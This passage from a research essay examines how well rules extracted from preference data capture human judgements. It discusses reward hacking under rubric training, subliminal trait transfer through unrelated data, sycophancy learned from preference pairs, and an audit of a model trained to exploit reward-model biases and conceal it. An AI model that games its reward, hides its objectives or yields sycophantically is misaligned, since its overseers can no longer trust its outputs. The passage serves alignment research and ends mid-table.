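Researchers can also write the rare cases. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that began with real requests for legal advice. Legal experts identified facts that would change how a chatbot should respond, such as the user's location or the involvement of vulnerable people. A language model then generated variations on each case, and members of the public judged the chatbot's possible responses. Caputo objects that the experts' choice of facts limits what the variations can reveal. Searching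 for rare cases by topic has the same limitation, because people can only search for kinds of cases they have thought of.

### The argument that no list is enough

Longer lists and better sampling would shorten the tail. Some philosophers have argued that no finite set of rules could eliminate it, because good judgement cannot be reduced to rules. The argument has four premises:

1. Rules in ordinary language leave some cases undecided.
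2. A feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another.
3. No finite list includes every circumstance that could change how a feature counts.
4. People with good judgement nevertheless decide many of these cases correctly.

If all four are true, any finite list, applied mechanically, will get some cases wrong that a person with good judgement would get right.

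The idea that rules leave cases undecided comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called it the "open texture" of language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but the rule-makers may not have thought about electric toy cars. Caputo quotes Hart's two reasons for this: "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The rule-makers did not foresee the toy car. They also had not decided how much quiet to give up for children's enjoyment, so more careful wording could not have expressed their decision.

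Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature's significance can change from case to case. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. In one of Dancy's examples, the lender turns out to have stolen the book from a library, so the borrower no longer has that reason.

Preference data may contain a similar case. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A rule against mentioning it would fit the data well but would be wrong when someone asked how to reduce their carbon emissions.

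John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no formula can capture a person's moral outlook. However carefully someone writes theirs down as a code, he says, cases will keep turning up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to them, even if they haven't changed their mind.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg case, from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), is the best-known illustration of a person outperforming a rule. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular night, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg will ignore the formula. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula do so too often, and that this does more harm than good. People can recognise a genuine exception, but the review is a reason to doubt that their departures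 from a rule usually reflect good judgement.

### Replies

Exceptions may follow further rules. A broken leg that keeps a professor from the cinema falls under the simple rule that people who can't get to a cinema don't go, which also covers flu and heavy snow. That rule has exceptions too, such as a professor whose friend can take him in a wheelchair and a van. If each new layer of rules covers fewer cases than the last, the residual could keep shrinking without reaching zero. That may be good enough if the remaining cases are not severe.

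This reply is decisive when the target is a reward model. A reward model is a program with a finite number of weights, so a finite procedure already reproduces all of its choices. We don't yet know whether a list of rules short enough to read could also reproduce them. McDowell's argument is about good judgement and doesn't settle that question.

Another reply is that broad principles can cover cases nobody foresaw. Dworkin held that judges should interpret laws in light of the values behind them. For example, any rule about hats has exceptions, because some people uncover their heads to pray and others cover them, but both practices can express piety. Caputo compares Dworkin's approach with Constitutional AI and proposes adding higher-order principles for resolving conflicts, which could give more weight to minority rights. Such a principle might apply to very few preference pairs but still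 determine which response is preferred in them.

Anthropic researchers tested how far one broad principle could go by training models to do roughly what is "good for humanity". According to Caputo, the resulting models were fairly well aligned and detected harm better than a model trained on human feedback, although specific principles gave finer control. But the researchers acknowledged that the AI decides what the phrase means, presumably based on its training data. A principle this broad applies to every pair because it leaves nearly all of the content to the executor. A list containing only this principle would have a small residual, but an auditor would learn very little from it.

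A third approach relies more on cases than on rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judges reason mainly by analogy with earlier decisions, and that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. An extracted list could include a few example pairs for each rule, including some near the rule's limits. However, any two cases are alike in countless ways, and Sunstein later accepted that some theory is needed to identify the similarities that matter. Caputo recommends combining principles with examples but leaves testing whether this improves alignment to future experiments.

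### What held-out pairs can test

Researchers can partly measure open texture by checking how often readers disagree about whether a rule applies. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, two language models agreed on this 82.8% of the time, while one model agreed with itself on a second run 87.0% of the time, so most of the disagreement between the models could be noise.

Held-out pairs can also show whether a feature's significance changes with the type of prompt, because a rule based on that feature would then be reliably right for one type and reliably wrong for another. Each reversal supports Dancy's claim that a feature's significance depends on context, but it also gives researchers an exception they can write down.

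A finite dataset cannot prove that every possible list of rules is incomplete. Researchers can check whether the residual keeps falling as they add rules, but a random held-out sample contains mostly the same kinds of cases as the training data. Preference pairs from a later period or a different group of users are a better test of unforeseen cases.

A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates how often new kinds of cases will appear. If researchers sort N preference pairs into kinds, and n₁ of those kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next pair is of a new kind is about n₁/N. With 300 such kinds among 10,000 pairs, about 3% of new pairs from the same source would be of kinds missing from the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the researchers sort the pairs, and it doesn't show whether the existing rules would fail on the new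 kinds.

The premise about good judgement is the hardest to test, because preference labels usually come with no independent record of which choice was right.

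## Evidence on safety-relevant judgements in the unexplained part

Safety is a partial exception because the builders of a safety benchmark decide in advance which response to each prompt is right. Researchers can therefore check whether rules, reward models and voters select that response, and then test three hypotheses about the choices that extracted rules don't predict.

The noise hypothesis is that the choices the rules leave unexplained are mostly careless or arbitrary, so a longer list of rules would not improve safety. The protective hypothesis is that they include good judgements about rare dangers, such as favouring an answer that advises someone who has been drinking not to drive. The harmful hypothesis is that they include preferences a developer would reject, such as favouring answers that help with crimes, so the list looks more benign than the data.

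| Hypothesis | New annotators, shown the mispredicted pairs | Reward model trained on the same labels, compared with the rules on a safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Split, or side with the rules | About as safe |
| Protective | Choose the safer response, against the rules | Safer |
| Harmful | Choose the less safe response, against the rules | Less safe |

Each hypothesis could be true of a different dataset or a different part of the same dataset. Like held-out agreement, the benchmark comparison needs the executor's score without rules as a baseline, because a language model's own safety training can produce a good score.

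### LMArena voters and refusals

The best evidence for the harmful hypothesis comes from votes on LMArena. Movva and colleagues found that refusing the user's request had a larger effect on these votes than any other feature, lowering a response's win rate by 31 percentage points after correcting for length. Voters may have been right to reject some of those refusals, since chatbots also refuse harmless requests. But when the researchers read pairs in which the feature was strong, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with answers that supplied the unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer in these pairs.

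Avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions also lowered the win rate by 14 points, and the effect remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Annotators had the opposite preference in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix preference datasets, and mixing these two would mean training on contradictory labels.

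Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method on LMArena votes. Four of the top ten Inverse Constitutional AI rules predicted the votes, as did seven of the top ten features from their own method. None of the rules captured the preference for unsafe answers, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed it. The rules tended to be general, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity".

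The refusal feature appeared in 16% of pairs, so it was not rare. The rules also missed Markdown formatting, which voters strongly preferred and which appeared in 45% of pairs, so the method's failure was not specific to safety. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. When the researchers tested the lists of rules and features separately, eight rules and eight features each predicted the labels. When they put both lists into one regression, all eight rules still helped, but only four features did. The method can evidently find preferences about harm when most of the data concerns harm.

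Its 10% threshold may have contributed to the miss on LMArena. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. A rule that applied only to explicit refusals would have fallen below the threshold, while a broader one would have passed.

Held-out agreement would not have revealed the omission. Suppose the 31-point effect means that the refusing response wins 34.5% of the time and the other response wins 65.5%. A rule against refusals would then be 15.5 points more accurate than a coin flip on 16% of pairs, which adds about 2.5 points to overall agreement. Many agreement figures in this field have margins of error that large.

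### Relabelling up to 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues then tested whether these votes affect a reward model. They trained one from Llama-3.2-3B on the LMArena data, and others after reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They scored each model on the safety subset of RewardBench 2. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each case in that subset has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

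With the original labels, the reward model ranked the correct response first in only 8.9% of safety cases. Noise alone could not explain this, because a model that had learned nothing about safety would score about 25%. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy to 46.2%, while scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. The two LMArena releases that the researchers used contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the data caused much of the poor safety performance.

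This experiment is strong evidence that the preference was real, that the reward model learned it, and that a developer who knows about it can reduce it. But the reward model still failed more than half of the cases, so the experiment doesn't show that it became safe. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot on its scores. Reversing a label both removes a label against refusing and adds one in favour, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of these two changes.

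The researchers selected the pairs by the feature's numerical value. A developer with only a written rule would need a language model to find the relevant pairs, and might find a somewhat different set.

The experiment also does not support the protective hypothesis. The extracted list omitted an unsafe judgement. To describe LMArena voters accurately, it would need a rule like "prefer the response that complies with a harmful request". Giving severe cases more weight would only make that omission matter more.

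The same votes affect LMArena's public rankings of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 chatbots gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Extracted rules on safety benchmarks

The protective hypothesis predicts that extracted rules will do worse on safety than a reward model does, and worse than they do on other subjects. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern. Its method extracts about 1,000 criteria from about 36,600 examples in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, by looking for new criteria in the pairs that the current ones get wrong or barely get right. For each new prompt, a small network picks the six most relevant criteria, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, applies them.

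| Judge | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench 2, safety | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Average of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 95.7% | 96.7% | 64.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no criteria | 91.4% | 83.3% | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own criteria for each prompt | 88.1% | 84.4% | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, extracted criteria | 82.8% | 72.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |

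The extracted criteria barely changed the judge's average score, but they lowered its accuracy on the two safety subsets by 9 and 11 points. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop. The criteria probably displaced some of the protective judgement that the judge applied without them.

It is less clear whether the HelpSteer3 annotators made protective judgements that the criteria then lost. The dataset covers general conversation, code, several languages and science, and may contain few dangerous requests, whereas the Skywork model was trained on specific safety data. A fairer comparison would train a reward model on the HelpSteer3 examples used to extract the criteria. If that model beat the criteria on safety, the missing judgements must have been in the data. Extraction would not be the cause if the model did equally badly.

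Sun and colleagues also compared their extracted criteria with criteria that people wrote for each prompt in RubricBench, a set of 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 82.8% for the extracted criteria and 83.1% for the human ones. On safety, the extracted criteria scored 83.8% and the human ones 92.5%. The researchers attribute this gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse and when to add a warning. The protective hypothesis predicts such a gap, but the sample is small. Nearly all the safety scores in the comparison are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 pairs, so the gap would be seven pairs.

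### The case for noise

Not every extracted list makes a judge worse on safety. Xie and colleagues' rubrics raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, by about two points in the safety category about refusals and barely changed it in the other safety category. Accuracy on ordinary chat rose by nearly seven points. The rubrics don't seem to have displaced the judge's own protective judgement, but such a small safety gain is weak evidence that they added any. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics from general conversations may not capture specialised areas such as adversarial safety, where users try to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

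Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *C3AI* that a short list of principles can be enough. They started with 58 principles written by people, used a statistical method from psychology to group overlapping ones, and kept the 15 most informative. A model trained on those 15 performed well on safety benchmarks and kept its abilities in reasoning and mathematics. At least on those benchmarks, the other 43 principles added little. But the principles came from existing lists, so the experiment can't show what extraction from preference data would omit. Benchmarks also tend to test well-known dangers, so a principle about an unusual danger could be valuable without affecting the score.

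Some errors clearly come from the labels. In Sun and colleagues' test on RubricBench, the extracted and the human criteria both failed on 42 pairs, which the researchers attributed to subjective preferences, the judge's limited ability and wrong labels. The SEAL researchers also often could not tell the two responses in a pair apart. *Beyond Rubrics* sorts the failures of rubric-guided judges by type and includes a separate category for failures that the rubric did not cause.

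On RubricBench, though, noise accounts for a minority of the failures. The extracted criteria were wrong on 197 pairs, and the human criteria got 155 of those right, or 79%. In one of these pairs, a user asked the chatbot to polish a self-introduction for graduate school. The extracted criteria favoured a response with four bullet points of advice over one that contained the rewritten text, because no criterion covered whether the response had done the task.

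This percentage would probably be lower in ordinary preference data. The benchmark's builders chose pairs on which superficial features mislead judges. People also wrote new criteria for every prompt, and no short list can match that. The human criteria were themselves imperfect, since the extracted criteria were right on 152 pairs that the human criteria got wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

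All three hypotheses assume that a judgement can be found by reading the pairs. Research on subliminal learning casts doubt on this. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes their best-known experiment, in which they told GPT-4.1 to write sequences of numbers and to "imbue" them with a love of owls. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, though no list of rules extracted from the numbers would have mentioned owls.

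The effect is most consistent when the two models derive from the same original, but it can be weak even then. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models, each trained on 10,000 number sequences written by a copy of itself, and the two Llama models barely changed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cautions that its detailed results come mostly from preferences for animals in very small models, and that other traits may transfer differently.

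Preference data can carry such effects as well. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a biased judge's labels alone can shift a model of the same kind, though unevenly, and only weakly when the judge gave its verdicts as text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that subsets of ordinary preference datasets can give a model a new trait, and that this works across different families of models. Their explanation starts from an approximation,

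log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩,

where P is the probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under an instruction s, such as "always answer in Spanish". The functions ψ and φ turn text into long lists of numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Most responses have nothing to do with Spanish, but the instruction still makes each of them slightly more or less likely. A dataset in which thousands of these tiny effects point the same way can teach the model to answer in Spanish without containing a word of it.

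Extraction methods would miss an effect of this kind even if someone could put it into words. Suppose the preferred response has more of some subtle quality in 51% of 25,000 pairs. A rule describing that quality would beat chance by only one percentage point, too little for the method to keep it. But the pairs that favour the quality would outnumber the others by 500, and training on the whole set would push the model towards it.

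### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Researchers had selected the subsets in those experiments to produce the effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the real preference data behind OLMo 3, an open language model. A simulated user objected to the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions, for example by saying "I think you are wrong". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on preference pairs and 32% of the time afterwards.

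The researchers traced most of the increase to about half of the data. In that half, the preferred response always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. After training on this half alone, a model gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels lowered this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

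Almost nothing in the text of the pairs pointed to this. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples contained a user correcting the chatbot on a fact, and in those the user was usually right to ask for an update. The preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A rule extracted from such pairs would favour responses that reject false premises, and an auditor who read it would expect the trained model to become less sycophantic.

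Filtering the data did not reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the examples that an attribution method had linked most closely to it. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

The label residual does not reveal such a problem. A rule to choose the more capable answer might predict nearly every label in the half with one large and one small model, leaving almost no residual, and the trained model would still become sycophantic. The study covers only trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, and its methods train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The preferred responses may also share a readable quality that the researchers did not measure, such as a more accommodating tone.

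Other ways of extracting text may do better than reading pairs. Hu and colleagues tried to recover the instruction behind datasets of numbers written by a model that had been told to love a particular animal. When a language model read examples and proposed instructions, much as in rule extraction, it named the animal in none of 20 runs. Their own method finds a string of numbers that makes the whole dataset as predictable as possible when it replaces the model's instructions, then asks the model to put that string into words. This named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, and some of these runs produced phrases such as "a profound love for cats".

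The method also worked on 25,000 real preference pairs that the researchers had selected to encourage either sycophancy or malice. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs produced text from which an auditing model could identify the trait. Runs on random pairs almost never did. The recovered text can include invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates, and the method has not yet been tested on a dataset with a hidden effect that nobody planned.

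### An audit with a known answer

For most preference data, nobody has a full list of the important rules, so the fraction an audit has found is unknown. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by giving a model a known objective for auditors to find. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model through its behaviour, internal workings and training data.

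*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four teams found an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. The fourth team had no access to the training data. This suggests that reading the data can expose a hidden preference that questioning the model does not, which is encouraging for anyone who extracts rules from preference pairs. But four teams are a small sample, and only one of them worked without the data. A protective judgement that affects one pair in 200 would also leave far fewer traces than a deliberately trained objective.

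*AuditBench* extends the approach to many models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same targets. But its targets are finished models, whereas a test of rule extraction would have to hide rules in the preference data.

### A test with planted rare rules

Findeis and colleagues planted three rules in 30 preference pairs, so each rule was common. No experiment has yet planted protective rules at known, low frequencies and measured how often extraction finds them.

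Researchers could begin with 20,000 pairs and label most of them using a few ordinary preferences, such as for length and clear formatting. They would then add pairs labelled by protective rules. One rule might select the response that asks for a child's weight before suggesting a dose of medicine, and another the response that advises against driving after drinking. In many of these pairs, the ordinary preferences should favour the other response, because otherwise a rule about length could also explain the labels. Finally, the researchers would reverse a random 20% of all labels to simulate noise.

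The table gives the number of relevant pairs for a rule at each frequency, and its expected net score under Inverse Constitutional AI's ranking.

| Frequency of the planted rule | Relevant pairs | Correct minus incorrect votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 2% | 400 | 240 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 12 |

A rule that favours longer responses, applies to every pair and is right 57% of the time would score 2,800. It would rank above all of these rules, although each of them is right 80% of the time. The default threshold would also remove every rule below 10%, so researchers should run each method with and without its threshold.

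Scoring needs two measures. First, people who don't know which rules are in the data could judge whether any extracted rule matches a planted one. Second, the executor could judge a few hundred new pairs for each planted rule, with and without the list of extracted rules, because most language models would already reject responses that encourage drunk driving. Some runs should contain no planted rules, to show how often a method reports a protective rule that isn't in the data.

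Training a reward model on the same pairs would help interpret the results. If the model follows a planted rule that the list omits, the protective hypothesis is true of that dataset, and an auditor who relied on the list would not know about the protection. If the model hasn't learned the rule either, the dataset probably had too few examples of it, and a better extraction method would not make the model safer.

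The researchers should also plant the reverse of each rule, such as a preference for telling people who have been drinking that they are fine to drive. Language models might be less likely to propose a harmful rule than a protective one. If so, extraction would find protective rules more often even when both kinds are equally common in the data, and extracted lists would make preference data look safer than it is. This could partly explain why the LMArena preference went unnoticed, though Findeis and colleagues did extract some rules in favour of bad answers from reversed labels.

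The results would help in judging what it means when a list of rules extracted from real data includes none about a particular danger. If a method finds 80% of the rules planted at a frequency of 0.5%, the absence of such a rule is fairly good evidence that the data contains none at that frequency, but it is almost no evidence if the method finds only 5%.

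## Training on the rules alone: when a small residual grows

All the residuals discussed so far come from existing responses. Once a developer trains a chatbot to satisfy a list of rules, the chatbot writes different responses, and the rules may fail on those far more often. A criterion that rarely mattered when people chose between the old responses can matter in most choices between the new ones.

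### A two-criterion example

Suppose people want medical advice to be complete and clear. They give each response a score for coverage and a score for clarity, and its value is the sum of the two. The extracted list has one rule, "prefer the response that covers more", and doesn't mention clarity. Covering more makes a response less clear, slowly at first and then steeply, along the curve

coverage² + clarity² = 100.

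The table shows what happens to a chatbot as it trains on this rule.

| Stage of training | Coverage (written) | Clarity (unwritten) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Middle | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The value peaks at about 14.1, when coverage is about 7.1. Suppose the preference pairs all come from the untrained chatbot, whose responses score below 7 for coverage. In each pair, the response that covers more is better, so the rule matches every label and the residual is zero. Late in training, when every response scores above 7.1, the response that covers more is always worse, and the residual on new pairs is 100%, even though the rule, the executor and people's preferences have stayed the same.

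No extraction method could have found the missing criterion, clarity, in the original pairs, because the clearer response lost in every pair.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an AI system optimises a goal that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could still reduce it and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes.

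The final state isn't necessarily worse than the starting one. If something else stopped clarity from falling below 8, training in the example would end at a value of 14. Real training also usually stops early, and the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot limits how much the responses change.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that errors in a reward are harmless, even under strong optimisation, when they are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough. But if, for example, large errors occur only in mediocre responses, those responses will get the highest scores. When a list omits a criterion, the error is the omitted part of the true value, so the error and the true value will usually be related.

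### The implicit-criteria bound

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive a limit on how far missing criteria can distort a single training step. They assume that the true reward for a response y to a prompt x is

U(x, y) = Σ_written w_k f_k(x, y) + Σ_unwritten w_k f_k(x, y),

where f_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. The training reward R contains only the first sum. Each step changes the chatbot's weights in the direction of a gradient,

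g_U = E[ U(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ] for the true reward,

g_R = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ] for the written one,

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y. The result is

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √( E‖∇log π(y|x)‖² ) · Σ_unwritten |w_k|.

The proof is short. The difference between the gradients depends only on U − R, the score on the unwritten criteria. Each f_k is 0 or 1, so this score can't be larger in size than the total unwritten weight, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the product on the right. (The published proof has equals signs in its last steps where only "at most" holds, but the result is unaffected.)

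An intermediate step in the proof gives a more informative bound, which replaces the total unwritten weight with the standard deviation of the unwritten score across the chatbot's current responses. The standard deviation is at most half the total weight, and it is zero if all the responses do equally well on the unwritten criteria. A heavily weighted criterion can therefore have no effect on the original pairs but start to matter once training produces responses that differ on it.

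The bound relies on the strong assumptions that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, that the written criteria have the right weights, and that the grader applies them correctly. It also covers only one step of a simplified training algorithm, so it doesn't limit how far quality can fall over a whole run.

### Finding new criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues use the result to motivate a method that adds criteria as the chatbot changes. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so a response that also includes an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. People who write rubrics are unlikely to foresee every such addition, but comparing two responses can reveal it.

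At each training step, the method samples eight responses to each prompt from the current chatbot and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original chatbot or the version from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and lists differences the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into weighted criteria, looking especially for signs that a response is gaming the rubric. After a second prompt merges duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. The chatbot then trains on the old and new criteria together.

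The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows win rates on two general helpfulness benchmarks, including AlpacaEval with and without length correction.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Overall score from a language model | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
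| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With a fixed set of general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| With criteria from single responses added | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the original chatbot | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing responses worked better than any of the alternatives, but the gain of about eight points on AlpacaEval shrinks to between two and four after the length correction. By the corrected measure, the human-written criteria alone did not improve on the original chatbot. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to about 38%.

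The results don't show that the method recovered people's unwritten criteria. The language model proposes criteria without seeing preference labels, so the model rather than the labels determines which differences count as improvements. The researchers also didn't measure the gradient error that the theory concerns. But some of the new criteria, such as one requiring that a response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", clearly address gaming.

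Among later methods, *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the chatbot's errors to revise and reweight criteria during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Reward hacking means raising a reward without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested whether it still happens when a capable model grades the responses, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, each written for one prompt. The rubrics are not extracted from preferences, but they raise the same problem as extracted rules if they omit something important.

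The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what each one checks. Items that check whether a response contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Items that check whether it avoids something or gets something right had 8.6%. The table shows how often responses in the medical run with the stronger grader satisfied each kind.

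| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to contain | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Things to avoid or get right | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The biggest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Three leading models then compared the trained chatbot's responses with the original ones. They chose the trained chatbot's response on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original on 78.4% without it. Overall quality, rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

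This is strong evidence that a rubric can reward worse answers, but the size of the decline depends on the judges' instructions. The judges without the rubric still scored five listed qualities, including conciseness. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. This instruction favours the original chatbot. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link to missing criteria a correlation because they didn't train a second chatbot on a more balanced rubric.

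Overall quality on medical questions fell more than twice as much when the researchers used a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini. By the end of that run, the three leading models unanimously judged that the chatbot had not met 65% of the criteria for which it had newly received credit. Better grading would correct those errors but would not address the omissions.

Training on a rubric often helps at first, as in the toy example. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked a medical chatbot during training with a stronger judge that was not used to train it. The chatbot's score from this judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step made the later decline smaller. On science questions, the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with about 22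 without this change.

### Omitted criteria or the way they add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes that missing criteria are the main cause. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the benchmark's ordinary rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by doctors. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

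The paper attributes much of this to adding up the criteria, which lets a chatbot make up for missing the crucial advice by mentioning several minor things. When the researchers edited existing answers, naming one more item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combined. Giving credit for a group of criteria only if all of them held raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the grader give the whole list a single score raised it to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect.

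The method of combining criteria is part of the executor, so these results show that the choice of executor can affect a trained chatbot as well as a residual. They also contradict the implicit-criteria bound's assumption that true quality is a sum. But the best of these changes recovered less than 40% of the lost score, so missing criteria could also explain much of the loss. The harm also varied by subject. The corresponding score fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

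### AutoRule and reward hacking

AutoRule, which adds a rule score to the reward model's score, provides evidence that extracted rules can reduce reward hacking. Wang and Xiong trained one chatbot on this combined reward and three others on the reward model without the rules, making two passes through the data. On prompts like those used in training, two of the three comparison chatbots began to get worse after step 52, but the AutoRule chatbot did not. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has different prompts, the AutoRule chatbot finished about five points ahead of all three.

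The third comparison chatbot, whose settings the researchers had tuned to control length, also held steady on the familiar prompts, so rules were not the only way to prevent that decline. Each check used only 128 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The AlpacaEval lead was consistent across checkpoints, but its size is uncertain.

These results don't conflict with the evidence against training on rules alone, because none of the four runs used only the rules. A response that fails a criterion missing from the list can still score low on the reward model, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model can still earn no credit under the rules, so a chatbot has to do well on both to earn a high total.

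Wang and Xiong also argue that yes-or-no judgements on rules are harder to exploit than ordinary reward scores because they are simpler. Mahmoud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o-mini show that this depends on the grader, since their chatbot learned to get undeserved credit on such judgements.

### Rules plus a learned remainder

Adding a full reward model to the rules counts some qualities twice. If both favour clear formatting, the total reward will overvalue it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, avoid this by adding only the part of the reward model's score that the rules don't explain. They group each prompt's criteria under headings such as factual reliability and communication style, and use a linear regression to predict the reward model's score from the scores under those headings. The remainder is

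remainder = (reward-model score − score predicted from the rules) / standard deviation of the difference.

Here, a version of the model residual serves as a training signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts with different rewards and averaged its Arena-Hard v2.0 scores from late in training. Before this training, the model scored 61.8.

| Reward | Score | What a developer can inspect | What stays hidden |
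|---|---|---|---|
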